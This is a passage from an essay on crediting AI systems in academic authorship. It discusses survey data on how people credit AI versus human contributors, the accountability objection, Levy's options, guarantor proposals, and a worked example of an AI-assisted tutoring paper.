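- +3: your partner is the sole author

The researchers then turned the average scores back into levels. An average from -2.5 up to -1.5 counts as acknowledgement, and one from -1.5 up to -0.5 as secondary authorship. These are the averages for the different kinds and amounts of help:

| Partner's contribution | AI | Level for AI | Colleague | Level for colleague |
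|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | -2.74 | None | -2.15 | Acknowledgement |
| Revises organisation and structure | -2.10 | Acknowledgement | -1.56 | Acknowledgement |
| Improves readability | -2.04 | Acknowledgement | -1.63 | Acknowledgement |
| Checks facts | -1.95 | Acknowledgement | -1.72 | Acknowledgement |
| Adjusts tone and style | -1.83 | Acknowledgement | -1.45 | Secondary author |
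| Writes a few sentences | -1.74 | Acknowledgement | -1.38 | Secondary author |
| Narrows the scope | -1.69 | Acknowledgement | -1.38 | Secondary author |
| Elaborates on your ideas | -1.17 | Secondary author | -0.69 | Secondary author |
| Adds new ideas | -1.03 | Secondary author | -0.79 | Secondary author |
| Does an equal share of the writing | -0.67 | Secondary author | -0.16 | Equal author |
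| Synthesises your notes into a text | -0.04 | Equal author | 0.17 | Equal author |
| Writes most of the text | 0.59 | Primary author | 1.19 | Primary author |
| Writes all of the text | 2.05 | Primary author | 2.70 | Sole author |

Survey respondents would acknowledge an AI for narrowing the scope and make it a secondary author for elaborating on ideas. They would make a human colleague a secondary author for as little as adjusting the tone.

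These boundaries are less clear than the labels suggest. A group split evenly between acknowledgement and secondary authorship would average -1.5, the boundary between them, without agreeing on either. For an AI that narrows the scope, the 95% confidence interval runs from -1.91 to -1.46, which includes that boundary. The result for new ideas is clearer, because its interval of -1.24 to -0.81 lies entirely within secondary authorship. On average, IBM's employees were willing to list an AI as an author for its ideas, which the ICMJE forbids.

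### Form and content

He and colleagues sort the nine kinds of help into form and content. Form covers spelling, organisation, readability and tone. Content covers checking facts, elaborating on ideas, adding new ones, narrowing the scope and synthesising notes. Across both kinds of partner, form averaged -1.94 and content -1.03, a gap almost as large as the one between an acknowledgement and secondary authorship. The difference was just as clear when the partner was an AI. One participant said that fixing grammar and spelling is editing, whereas original thought earns authorship in proportion to the contribution.

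The division explains less than these averages suggest. Fact-checking counts as content, yet it earned an AI slightly less credit than adjusting the tone did. The highest content score went to synthesising notes, but in that question "you" supply the notes and the ideas and the partner turns them into a text, so participants weren't rewarding original thought. They also disagreed widely about this task. The standard deviation for an AI was 1.54, or about a step and a half on the scale, so an average close to zero doesn't mean that most people chose equal authorship.

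Participants said that the kind of contribution mattered most. Those with an AI partner rated its importance at 4.39 out of 5, against 3.95 for initiative and 3.87 for amount. But they gave much more credit to an AI that wrote most of the text than to one that added new ideas. This comparison is a little unfair, since the amounts ranged up to a complete text and the question about ideas didn't specify their number or quality. Even so, the results only partly support giving ideas more credit than prose.

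When an AI wrote a complete text that the participant published unchanged, it scored higher if it had written the text unprompted (2.48) than if the participant had asked for it (1.85). For a colleague, being asked made no significant difference. It also didn't matter for either partner when the contribution was only ideas or feedback. He et al. noted at the time that AI systems that produce complete work unprompted were not yet widespread, and one participant thought this was impossible.

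### The tutoring paper on the scale

On this scale, the AI would be a secondary author of the tutoring paper for its hypothesis, with a score of about -1.03. The score for its draft depends on the paper's length. If the paper has 7,200 words, the AI's 3,600 surviving words are half of it, which scores -0.67 and again makes the AI a secondary author. If the paper has 4,500 words, the AI wrote most of it and becomes the primary author, with a score of 0.59. Some participants would also have considered the 2,400 words that Ana and Ben cut. One said they would be much less inclined to call an AI an author if most of its text had to be changed for accuracy.

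The survey item closest to Ben's check of the code is a colleague who finds incorrect information, which scored -1.72. He would get an acknowledgement for that work alone. IBM's employees might therefore have listed the AI as an author and acknowledged Ben, while a journal that follows the ICMJE would exclude the AI and could well list Ben as an author.

The survey doesn't cover help like the regression, because every item concerns writing and none concerns data analysis, code or study design. Participants who imagined a research paper read that it described "a research study that you conducted", so they had already done the research themselves before the partner helped. This also makes the survey's new ideas a weaker match for the AI's hypothesis. A new idea for the write-up of a completed study might be a point for the discussion section, whereas the AI's hypothesis determined part of what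 Ana's study tested.

The survey also covered each contribution separately, so it doesn't show whether a participant who would acknowledge an AI for one small job would make it an author for doing five. Adding up the scores wouldn't show this either, because they stand for ranked categories and there is no reason to think that two acknowledgements add up to an authorship.

### Credit and blame for the person who uses the AI

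Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked about the user rather than the AI. They ran the same preregistered experiment with representative samples in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, totalling 1,802 people. Participants judged someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model trained further on that person's earlier work, produced without AI.

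Users of a personalised model generally got more credit for a good result than users of a standard one. Personalisation did not significantly affect blame for a bad result, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. In the UK, people who used any kind of model got more blame than people who used none.

These results suggest that if Ana's AI had learned from her ten previous papers, she would get more credit for a good draft, presumably because more of it seems to come from her, and about as much blame for a bad one. *What Makes Creation Human?* describes a broader asymmetry, in which AI users bear full responsibility for a work but have to share the credit with the system. The paper calls this "losing on both sides" and concludes that authorship needs a clear standard, tied to a human who can defend the work. The experiment partly fits that description, since credit depended on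 which AI the person had used, while blame mostly did not.

Writers who use personalised AI seem to feel differently from the people who judge them. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that personalised AI undermined writers' sense of ownership. An AI that already sounds like Ana may leave her less to do. The writers' feelings are compatible with the judges' views, because feeling that a text is yours is different from deserving credit for it.

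Participants in that study also rated their own contribution to the ideas, structure and wording, and then rated the AI's contribution to each in separate questions. He and colleagues used a single scale in the IBM survey, on which any credit the AI loses automatically goes to the human, so their survey could not have shown the missing credit found in the novel experiment.

### Seven years of little change

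Henrickson and Leppänen (2026), in *Revisiting computer authorship*, repeated a survey from the winter of 2017–18, long before ChatGPT. The first round had 500 participants and the second, in the winter of 2024–25, had 200. Participants read a 243-word article about Finnish municipal elections with the byline "Valtteri" and said who the author was. They answered again after learning that Valtteri was a bot and that a person named John Smith had translated the party names, again after learning that a research team had developed the bot, and a final time after learning that various organisations had funded the team.

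By the last question, 35.8% of participants in the first survey and 34.5% in the second named the bot as the author, so ChatGPT apparently made no difference to that answer. Support for the research team as author fell from 18% to 8%, while the share who thought it impossible to name an author rose from 28.6% to 38%.

The second group was more educated, and over half its members had doctorates. Education could have explained the change, because in the first survey people with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say nobody could be named. But the share who said so rose by eight or nine percentage points both among people with a master's degree or doctorate and among everyone else.

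Far more participants named the bot than named John Smith or the research team. Many did express the view that authorship still feels centred on humans, and UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* summarises the findings that way. The result may be less stable than it seems, because both groups read the same article by the same old bot. Participants called the article dry and terribly written, and they might have answered differently about a good essay by a current model.

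The survey asked people to pick one author, but some proposed joint authorship between Valtteri and John Smith. One of them called Smith "definitely a minor author" whose role was too small for the title of author. Others wanted different words for different kinds of contribution. Henrickson and Leppänen conclude that "authorship" may not be the best term for computer-generated text. Their conclusion favours using a contributor statement over arguing about the byline.

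Journal editors expressed similar views. Most of those quoted in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* agreed that AI systems should not be credited as authors, so they were stricter than IBM's employees. But they had more trouble saying where assistance turns into delegation. One said that using AI to correct grammar "feels very different from using it to draft an argument", which is roughly the line between form and content. Another found the distinction between assistance and authorship hard to define in practice.

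### Whether less credit for an AI is bias

In the IBM survey, the AI scored below the colleague on 15 of the 17 contributions, and the difference was statistically significant for 11. It received a lower level of credit for six of them. He et al. count seven, but that includes unrequested recommendations, for which the AI received a higher level.

Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote working. They told each person that the sender had written it alone, that he had refined it with an AI, or that an AI had written all of it. The text was the same within each format, but participants trusted it less, found it less authentic and were less willing to rely on it when told that an AI had been involved. They also thought it important for people to disclose AI use, although they penalised those who did.

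The same happens with fiction. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people judged creative writing more harshly if they believed an AI had produced it, and this proved very hard to change. *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which 1,682 people rated six short stories. They rated the AI's stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Readers who believed a person had written the AI's stories rated them even higher.

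A story doesn't get worse when its reader learns who wrote it, so rating its quality lower for that reason is a bias. Credit is different, because it depends on how a work was made as well as on how good it is. Even if two translations are identical, a translator who spent a month on hers has a claim to credit that someone who pressed a button doesn't. Whether the lower credit for AI is justified depends on the reasons for it.

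Effort is one reason AI gets less credit than a person for the same help. In the IBM survey, participants with a human partner gave more weight to the amount of the contribution than those with an AI partner, and one of them said this was because of the effort involved. Nobody mentioned the AI's effort. The gap in credit also grew with the amount of writing, from 0.36 for a few sentences to 0.65 for the whole text, as we would expect if participants were counting hours of human work. Effort doesn't explain the gap of 0.59 for correcting spelling, which takes a colleague little time. Participants may have been thinking of spellcheckers, since one said that help Microsoft's spell check or Grammarly could provide isn't really a contribution.

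Some participants gave the human extra credit for directing the AI, and one cited the work of writing prompts and choosing a model. If that explains the difference between the AI and colleague cases, the difference should disappear when the AI acts without being asked. An AI that wrote a complete text unprompted scored 2.48 and a colleague who did so scored 2.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is the survey's best evidence that participants were applying a principle and not just giving AI less credit. The principle still needs justifying, because asking a colleague for a complete article also takes instructions, and participants gave themselves less credit for those.

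The gap for ideas was fairly narrow, at 0.24, and not statistically significant. It should have been the widest if participants had thought AI systems incapable of real originality. The average shortfall was 0.48 for form and 0.29 for content.

A more fundamental argument is that an AI isn't the kind of thing that can be an author. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that ChatGPT cannot assert or promise anything, has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for what it produces. If this is right, ChatGPT's authorship score should never rise above -2, even when it writes everything. The argument can't justify treating ChatGPT as an author and scoring it half a point below a colleague.

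But the AI's lower average could come from a minority who object on principle. Suppose that six in seven participants gave an AI that wrote the whole text the same 2.70 as a colleague, and the rest held that an AI can only be acknowledged. The average would be 2.03, almost exactly what the AI received. The AI's scores were more spread out than the colleague's, with a standard deviation of 1.56 against 0.93, but such a split would have spread them even further. Most likely, a few people reject AI authorship on principle and others are more mildly reluctant. In the written comments, one participant believed that an author must be a person unless the AI produced the material alone, and another treated the AI exactly as they would a colleague.

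Giving an AI less credit therefore makes sense if credit rewards effort or shows who directed the work, but not if it records who did what. If an AI wrote half of a paper, a statement that puts its share at a third credits the human authors with writing they didn't do. This could harm a researcher who competes with them for a job, though it doesn't harm the AI. In their paper, He and colleagues worry that applying existing contributor frameworks to AI would perpetuate the bias, and they are developing a toolkit of attribution techniques specifically for AI.

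### What opinion can and cannot settle

Bylines and acknowledgements work only if readers understand them, so readers' opinions carry some weight in deciding how to credit AI. If most readers took "second author" to mean a person who had contributed ideas and could discuss them, a journal that listed an AI there would mislead them, even if the AI deserved the credit. Surveys can also show which distinctions people find natural. Most of IBM's employees would find it absurd to give an AI the same recognition for punctuation as for new ideas.

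The opinions collected in these experiments can't show that a contribution deserves credit, because participants had no draft in front of them and no way to tell whether an idea was original or an analysis sound. People are also unreliable judges of their own share. According to *Authorship Drift* (2026), earlier studies found that what users claim to have written differs from their measured contribution, and few studies have examined both together. The IBM survey cast every participant as the writer, which may have encouraged them to favour themselves. They put themselves slightly ahead (-0.16) even of a human colleague who did an equal share of the writing. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* found that people were less likely to declare an AI's help than a person's, even when they didn't feel that the text was theirs.

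Results also depend on who is surveyed. Everyone in the IBM survey had used generative AI, and almost a third developed, designed or studied it at work. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a controlled study with 261 participants, found that disclosing AI help generally made the writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant and sometimes appreciated the help. A survey of the general public might therefore produce lower scores for AI than IBM's did, while a survey of scientists could produce higher or lower ones.

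Using surveys to justify credit rules can also be circular, because participants may base their answers on existing rules. One participant in the IBM survey tried to recall how book publishers treat editors and answered accordingly, so a journal can't count that answer as independent support for the publishers' practice. But existing rules don't explain all the answers, since participants made an AI a secondary author for contributions that no major publisher would accept as grounds for authorship.

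The reasons respondents give are sometimes more useful than their scores, because a journal can assess a reason on its merits, however few respondents gave it. For example, one IBM employee had often followed up with papers' authors and wondered how anybody would do that with an AI.

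## The accountability objection to crediting AI as an author

The IBM employee who wondered how anybody would follow up with an AI about its paper had reached the main argument against AI authorship from the practical end. Editors and philosophers put it more formally:

1. An author of a paper must be accountable for it.
2. An AI cannot be accountable for a paper.
3. Therefore, an AI cannot be an author of a paper.

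The objection's premises are not about what the AI contributed, so a larger or better contribution doesn't refute them. Anyone who designs a graded model that allows an AI on the byline has to reject one of the premises.

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group objected to both the breadth and the justification of *Nature*'s rule against AI authors, and proposed continuity and creditworthiness as more relevant considerations. Applying these would give different answers for different papers, whereas the rule always gives the same one. But someone who accepts that authors must be accountable and that an AI cannot be can agree that an AI's contribution was large, survived into the final text and would have earned a person credit, and still deny that it made the AI an author. The criticism therefore needs a further argument against one of those two premises.

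### Four senses of "accountable"

"Accountable" can mean at least four things in this debate, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both premises.

In its weakest sense, accountability means being able to explain what you did and why. AI systems can do some of this, and Kaebnick and colleagues allow that an AI may be able to explain how an article was produced. If a reader asked the AI in the tutoring example why it had chosen its regression, it would give reasons, which might be better than Ben's but might not be the ones behind the choice. Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini cite research in which AI systems reasoned badly in ways that were hard to detect from outside. They also point out that AI systems change with every update, so it is unclear when a system is still the same one. A reader who has a question two years later may be able to ask only a successor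 system, or none at all.

Levy uses "answerability" to mean the ability to vouch for a paper's conclusions and the methods that produced them, which is more demanding than producing an explanation. He accepts that an AI cannot vouch for a paper in this way.

According to Pennock and co-authors, someone is morally responsible for an act if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, because the child cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. The parent who should have been watching may be. On this view, AI research agents resemble the child because they make things happen but neither understand duties nor have any inner motivation to fulfil them. Pennock and co-authors see too little evidence that current systems have the traits moral agency requires, such as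 consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity for guilt. They admit that the question is controversial and that some philosophers require less. They add that only a moral agent can validly consent to publication, so an AI without moral agency could not approve the final version.

An author may have to answer in court for libel or plagiarism, and an AI has no legal standing, though legislators could change that. Corporations have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years without being conscious, and Pennock and co-authors think AI systems might acquire legal status more easily than moral status. But they deny that legal status would be enough to make an AI an author. If they are right, the objection must ultimately rest on something other than the law.

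The last sense of accountability is exposure to sanctions. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that a journal needs a guarantor, "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they turn out to be false. An AI has no career to damage. Hurshman and colleagues note that language models lack interests, so they cannot be harmed by blame or benefit from credit. A company can withdraw or retrain a model that makes mistakes, but that is closer to replacing a faulty fuel pump than to disciplining a researcher, to use a comparison from Pennock and co-authors. Sanctions also work in advance, because a scholar who fears the embarrassment of a correction has a reason to check the references before submitting.

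An AI can therefore partly meet the first requirement, but it has no moral responsibility, no legal liability and nothing to lose. Kaebnick and colleagues base their case on moral responsibility, which they hold only persons can have.

### Whether the requirement is arbitrary

Even if an AI cannot be morally responsible, those who object to AI authorship have to explain why that should keep it off a byline. Kaebnick and colleagues concede that their argument may look like "sheer stipulation", since they grant that an AI might one day write as well as a human author but reserve the title of author for members of the moral community. They reply that their journals exist partly to foster a community of people who think responsibly about ethics in health care and biology, not just to generate publishable papers.

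That is a reasonable aim for a bioethics journal, but it matters less for a journal whose readers mostly want to know whether tutoring works. It also supports requiring human authors more than it supports excluding nonhuman ones. The tutoring paper has two human authors who could take part in a journal's community whether or not the byline included a third name.

Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, looks for a less arbitrary basis in copyright law. Moruzzi argues that the law already treats an author as someone who can bear responsibility for a work, and that this takes three things:

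- intentional agency, which means aiming to make a work of a certain kind;
- guided control over how the work turns out;
- relational expression, which means that the work presents a standpoint that others can attribute to the author and demand reasons for.

Moruzzi illustrates this with *Red Wall*, for which the artist Andy Goldsworthy spread wet red earth on a gallery wall and let it dry into a pattern of cracks. A dry lakebed may have similar cracks, but nobody planned them and there is nobody to praise or criticise. Moruzzi then replaces Goldsworthy with an AI-controlled robotic plasterer. The machine might regulate the room's humidity more precisely than he could, but humans calibrate and supervise it, and it has no standpoint it could defend or revise.

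On this account, the rule that only humans can be authors uses being human as a proxy for these capacities, so a future AI that had them could qualify. Moruzzi claims only that nobody has shown that current systems have all three capacities in the form that authorship requires.

The account only partly applies to journals. Copyright protects expression, whereas a scientific byline also recognises people who collected or analysed data and may have written very little. Copyright law also requires little understanding from an author, while readers of a scientific paper hope that at least one contributor understood the statistics. Moruzzi shows that tying authorship to responsibility is an established practice with a rationale, which is a fairly good answer to the charge that the link is merely stipulated. It remains open whether every author of a scientific paper has to bear that responsibility.

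Moruzzi also thinks that authorship comes in degrees. A lead actor contributes a lot to a film's expression but has only partial control over the result, and a jazz improviser has looser control than a studio photographer. For Moruzzi, degrees of authorship must reflect more than what a contributor caused, which is all that counting an AI's words or analyses measures. They must also reflect intention, control and a standpoint to answer for, which most graded models leave out.

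### Levy's case from large collaborations

Levy disputes the first premise. He argues that scientific authors often cannot answer for their papers, and nobody thinks they should lose their authorship. A co-author who specialises in data analysis may not understand much of the hypothesis. A doctor at one site of a large clinical trial may contribute something nobody else could and have nothing useful to say about the rest. In a growing number of significant publications, not even the lead author understands both the overall argument and how each part works. Some sciences also rely on models that many people have modified over the years, in ways nobody can now reconstruct.

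The extreme case is a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination in the journal *Anaesthesia*, which Hurshman and colleagues cite because it has more than 15,000 co-authors. It is hard to believe that each of them could have defended the whole paper.

The ICMJE might reply that its fourth criterion only requires authors to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the work, which they could do without being able to answer the question themselves. Levy thinks this requirement is too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the study could meet it. The ICMJE's other criteria would exclude the coordinator anyway, which weakens this objection. However, the weaker reading does create a problem for those who want to exclude AI systems, because an AI agent can reply to a query, rerun an analysis and report a discrepancy, even though it cannot make a binding agreement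 to do so.

Defenders of the rule can also say that a common practice may be a bad one. Pennock and co-authors observe, in reply to a related objection, that journals never accepted ghost or honorary authorship merely because it was hard to detect. Their direct reply to Levy is that somebody must be responsible when data are irreproducible or an image looks fabricated, because flawed research can harm patients and the public. That is surely right, but it establishes only that each paper needs somebody to answer for it. The tutoring paper would still meet that requirement if its byline listed Ana, Ben and an AI. Excluding the AI requires showing that every author must answer for something.

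Levy's evidence mainly concerns the ability to explain and defend a whole paper. Large collaborations give good grounds for giving up the idea that each author answers for everything, but they don't refute the narrower requirement that each author answer for a part. The doctor at one trial site can't defend the statistical model, but the hospital can dismiss the doctor for inventing patients. Each of the vaccination paper's 15,000 authors can be held to account in this way for their own work, but no AI can.

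### Levy's three options

Levy concludes that journals must drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship, enforce it in full, or apply it only to each author's own contribution. A graded model might, for example, make the AI an author for an analysis but not for a draft.

| Option | AI as author for analysis | AI as author for drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Drop responsibility | Yes, if the analysis is a substantial intellectual contribution | Only if the journal regards drafting as one too |
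| Require responsibility for the whole paper | No, but perhaps a place in a second tier | No, with a weaker case for the second tier |
| Require responsibility for one's own part | No | No |

If journals dropped the responsibility requirement, they would grant authorship for a substantial intellectual contribution. Levy says they might then have to recognise that AI systems should already be authors. He doesn't rank contributions, but he gives proposing and refining hypotheses, gathering and analysing data, and interpreting results as examples of what scientific co-authors do. Choosing the regression for the tutoring paper fits that list, while turning finished results into prose fits it less well, at least in a science where the findings matter more than the wording. In philosophy, where working out the argument and writing it down are often the same activity, writing a draft might be a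 stronger basis for authorship.

The second option would exclude AI systems and a great many people from full authorship. Levy suggests a category of "authorship-lite" for those who make a significant intellectual contribution but can't answer for the paper as a whole. He has specialised human researchers in mind, but his category doesn't require accountability, so a journal would need a separate reason to exclude AI systems from it. The second option would also leave much of the most important collaborative research without full authors. Levy thinks authorship might then lose some of its status, and that this could be right if accountability belongs to the scientific community and not to individuals.

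Under the third option, an author makes a significant intellectual contribution and takes responsibility only for that contribution. Levy considers this the least disruptive choice, because most current authors would remain authors and hiring committees could keep using bylines. AI systems could not qualify, since they can't take responsibility even for a single regression.

Accountability itself does not separate analysis from drafting in any of these cases. A journal that wants to treat them differently has to decide which contributions are substantial, and it can apply that decision to authorship only if it first drops responsibility as a criterion.

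Ana can take responsibility for the AI's prose by reading it carefully and deciding that she agrees with it, but to do the same for the regression she needs to know enough statistics to judge it. Human authors can therefore answer for an AI's draft more easily than for its analysis, even though the analysis seems to deserve more credit.

### Answering for a part and for the whole

In March 2026, a group that included people from *Nature*, the JAMA Network and the publisher PLOS recommended something close to Levy's third option. The group's paper, *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026), accepts that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for all aspects of a study. It recommends that all authors remain accountable for their own contributions and that at least one member of the team take responsibility for the quality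 and integrity of the whole. That person must be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part.

The group also checked the websites of 146 leading American research universities. Of these, 145 had some guidance on authorship, but only 61 explicitly associated credit with accountability, and only 25 did so in the first paragraph. In the group's separate survey of journals, all those with a policy on AI excluded it from authorship on grounds of accountability. The first premise of the objection is therefore standard doctrine among journals, but most of the universities don't make the connection explicit.

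The addition fixes a weakness in purely local responsibility. If Ana answers only for her question and data, and Ben only for his check, nobody answers for the AI's choice of regression. Under the March recommendations, Ana might answer for the whole paper, including the regression, so the AI's inability to answer for its own part would no longer leave a gap. Kiermer and colleagues would still exclude the AI as an author, because they hold that nobody should have credit or accountability without the other.

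The argument for keeping credit and accountability together draws on human misconduct. An honorary author, such as a head of department who did nothing, takes credit for research and cannot answer for it. A ghost author, such as a company's unnamed writer, shapes a paper and avoids answering for it or declaring a conflict of interest. These are good reasons to keep credit and accountability together for people. An AI that ran an analysis does not closely resemble either kind of author, because it did the work and has no accountability to escape.

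Schuklenk separates credit from accountability completely. On his view, accountability comes with submitting a paper, through a named guarantor, and has nothing to do with who composed it. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved an AI's draft can be the guarantor. Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and colleagues had already argued for guarantors before generative AI existed.

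If a guarantor answers for the whole paper, the byline could simply record contributions, and an AI might appear on it. Pennock and co-authors attribute a proposal of this sort to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which AI systems could be authors while humans remained accountable, but they reject it. The main practical difficulty is that readers now assume that everyone named on a byline answers for at least part of the paper. A journal would therefore have to mark the guarantor clearly, and databases would have to keep the mark.

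### Authors who do not write

The objection excludes the AI from the byline but leaves open whether the humans who relied on it should be listed. Hurshman and colleagues argue that they can be authors even if they wrote none of the text. They imagine two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives a postdoc called Charlie a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. She criticises his draft, checks the argument and references in the revised version, and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model also called Charlie.

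Smith is an author under the ICMJE criteria because she helped conceive the work, reviewed it critically, approved it and agreed to answer for it. Jones did the same things, so Jones is also an author.

A rule that every author must write would exclude Smith, who wrote nothing, but it would also remove thousands of people from the vaccination paper's author list, many of whom collected or interpreted its data. The two cases do differ in that Smith is training a young researcher and Jones isn't. Hurshman and colleagues agree that this matters and that a journal might discourage the use of AI for that reason. But the difference doesn't show that Jones contributed less to her paper.

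One difference does affect authorship, and it counts in Jones's favour. Smith can rely on Charlie to answer for his share of the work, but Jones has nobody to share responsibility with, so she may have to vouch for every part of the paper herself. Hurshman and colleagues conclude, slightly paradoxically, that a careful Jones may be more of an author than Smith.

The argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because Jones supplied the thesis and the structure and engaged critically with the result. In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, Ryan (2026) argues that it would be false, or at least very misleading, for scholars to list themselves as the author of a text that they simply had an AI generate. Disclosure wouldn't help, in Ryan's view, because the scholar still didn't do the research. Ryan proposes a new kind of article, the "Research-Discovery Report", in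 which the scholar is the author of a report on what the AI produced and how. The scholar would submit the prompts, name the models and check what can easily be checked.

American copyright cases that Moruzzi discusses suggest where the line between Jones and Ryan's scholar might fall. In one, a man who had directed a printer in specific detail was the author of the map the printer drew. In another, a promoter who had given an animator only a general brief was not the author of the animation, even though the promoter had kept the right to approve the result.

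Ana did much more than approve. She chose the question and helped edit the draft heavily, so for the prose, her position is similar to Jones's. Her position is weaker for the regression, which she neither specified nor ran. Unless she or Ben understood the regression well enough to have rejected a bad one, they resemble the promoter for that part of the paper.

Some researchers will do far less than Ana and claim just as much credit. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, point out that a person who wanted undeserved authorship once had to deceive or conspire with whoever wrote the paper. Someone using a language model doesn't have to do either. The paper discusses an academic who published articles on seemingly unrelated topics and stated that ChatGPT had "partially generated" them. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant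 1% of the text or nearly all of it.

If an AI does almost everything, nobody may qualify as an author. Pennock and co-authors would solve this by requiring the humans to do more, preferably from the beginning. If it is too late for that, somebody could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. These are useful, although it is a little odd to add work to a finished study so that it can have an author. Schuklenk considers the whole difficulty a pseudo-problem, because editors cannot verify who wrote a manuscript, AI detectors are unreliable, and anybody who cares about credit, such as a hiring committee, can investigate it themselves. But a committee with a hundred applications is less able than an editor to find out what an applicant did.

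Hurshman and colleagues raise a related problem of fairness. Smith's paper lists Charlie as first author and Smith as last. Jones did the same work as Smith, but her paper lists her as the only author. A committee comparing their publication lists would think more of Jones. Hurshman and colleagues consider this a fairly weighty practical reason to give the AI the byline position a human would have had, though they don't commit to such a policy. The argument doesn't depend on the AI deserving anything. A contributor statement would solve the problem just as well if committees read it, but according to Kiermer and colleagues, no robust mechanism ensures that committees take contributors into account.

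### Credit below the byline

The accountability objection applies only to authorship, and a paper can also recognise people who aren't its authors. Journals routinely acknowledge technicians, language editors and colleagues who commented on a draft, none of whom answers for the paper. The objection therefore doesn't rule out crediting an AI in a separate statement.

The objection extends that far only if every kind of credit requires accountability. Kiermer and colleagues sometimes write as if they believed this, but they also describe recognition in the acknowledgements as a form of credit, so their principle makes better sense as a claim about the credit that comes with authorship. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five roles that attributions of authorship play: allocating credit, constructing a speaker, helping readers judge credibility, supporting accountability and creating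 an intellectual marketplace. If these roles are distinct, something could receive credit without being accountable.

Pennock and co-authors regard AI systems as tools, but they still want papers to state the model, version and precise contributions of any AI used, including whether it designed experiments or only carried them out. They also suggest giving each AI research agent a tracking number, similar to a researcher's ORCID identifier, so that others can trace errors associated with it. They insist that this would not make the agent an author. Such a record would contain most of the information that a graded contributor statement needs, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to call it credit.

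Crediting an AI is useful to humans, even though the AI cannot enjoy the credit, because it shows which parts of a paper its authors shouldn't receive credit for. A detailed enough disclosure could serve the same purpose, but "we used AI to assist with analysis and writing" would not.

Accountability is also a reason to grade AI contributions by kind, whatever credit they receive. Earp and colleagues support detailed disclosure, with prompts and outputs where necessary, when an AI analyses data, writes code, synthesises literature or produces figures, because readers need the details to judge whether the results are valid. They oppose requiring authors to submit every prompt used for ordinary writing help. For the tutoring paper, that would mean a full record of how the AI arrived at the regression and a short declaration about the draft.

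Any grades must apply only to contribution, not accountability. If a statement credits the AI with 80% of the analysis, the human authors, Ana and Ben, are still accountable for all of it.

### Shifting the blame and hiding the AI

Some readers and authors might take such a statement that way. Pennock and co-authors warn that people in complex organisations, such as hospitals and factories, tend to pass responsibility to someone or something else, and they expect researchers who use AI to do the same. Once a paper names the AI that did the analysis, its authors have an obvious excuse. Pennock and co-authors also foresee that companies which sell or use AI agents will want the law to recognise the agents as legal persons, so that liability falls on the agents.

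The worry is plausible, but it rests on how people behave in organisations rather than on evidence about bylines. The four-country experiment on credit and blame gives a little evidence that the excuse would fail, since its British participants blamed AI users more than others. But that experiment didn't compare AI systems with and without a formal title, and people might well find it easier to blame a "co-author" than a "tool".

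Leaving the AI out misleads readers in another way. Kiermer and colleagues say ghost authorship is wrong because it prevents others from holding the hidden contributor accountable and conceals possible biases. The concern about accountability doesn't apply to an AI, but the concern about bias does. Kaebnick and colleagues want authors to disclose the use of AI partly so that readers can look out for errors and understand where a bias might have come from. Hurshman and colleagues think Jones should disclose her use of a language model because readers would otherwise assume she had done more than she did.

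The newsletter Sentient Syllabus questions whether one can call an AI a mere tool, like a word processor, and also treat the use of its text as possible misconduct. Using a word processor is not misconduct. If the misconduct lies in concealing the AI's use, there must be something worth concealing. The natural explanation is that the AI composes sentences and ideas that readers would otherwise attribute to the author. An AI can do this without being an author, so this argument supports recording its work but not putting its name on the byline.

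A paper can address both worries by stating what the AI did and who is responsible for the work. Listing an AI on the byline with no named guarantor gives people the best excuse to avoid responsibility, while leaving out the AI's contribution misleads readers most. A contributor statement below a human byline avoids both problems, provided that it doesn't present the AI's share of the work as a share of the responsibility.

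### If Ben had missed the error

Suppose the AI's code had given a zero to every pupil who missed the final test. Ben doesn't notice, the paper appears, and a school drops its tutoring programme because of the result. A reader then finds the mistake and writes to the journal.

Knowing that an AI made an error doesn't settle who should answer for it. Moruzzi describes a formula by Chockler and Halpern that measures how much an outcome depended on a particular event. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event alone. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

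The AI's mistake gets a degree of 1 because the published result would have been right without it. Ben's oversight also gets a degree of 1 because he could have stopped the error by himself. Ana's failure to look at the code gets the same degree if she would have caught the error by looking. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so recording that the AI caused the error doesn't reduce Ben's part in it. This is a useful reply to anyone who tries to shift the blame. But the formula doesn't account for what each party knew or what duties they had, so it can't show who should answer for the error.

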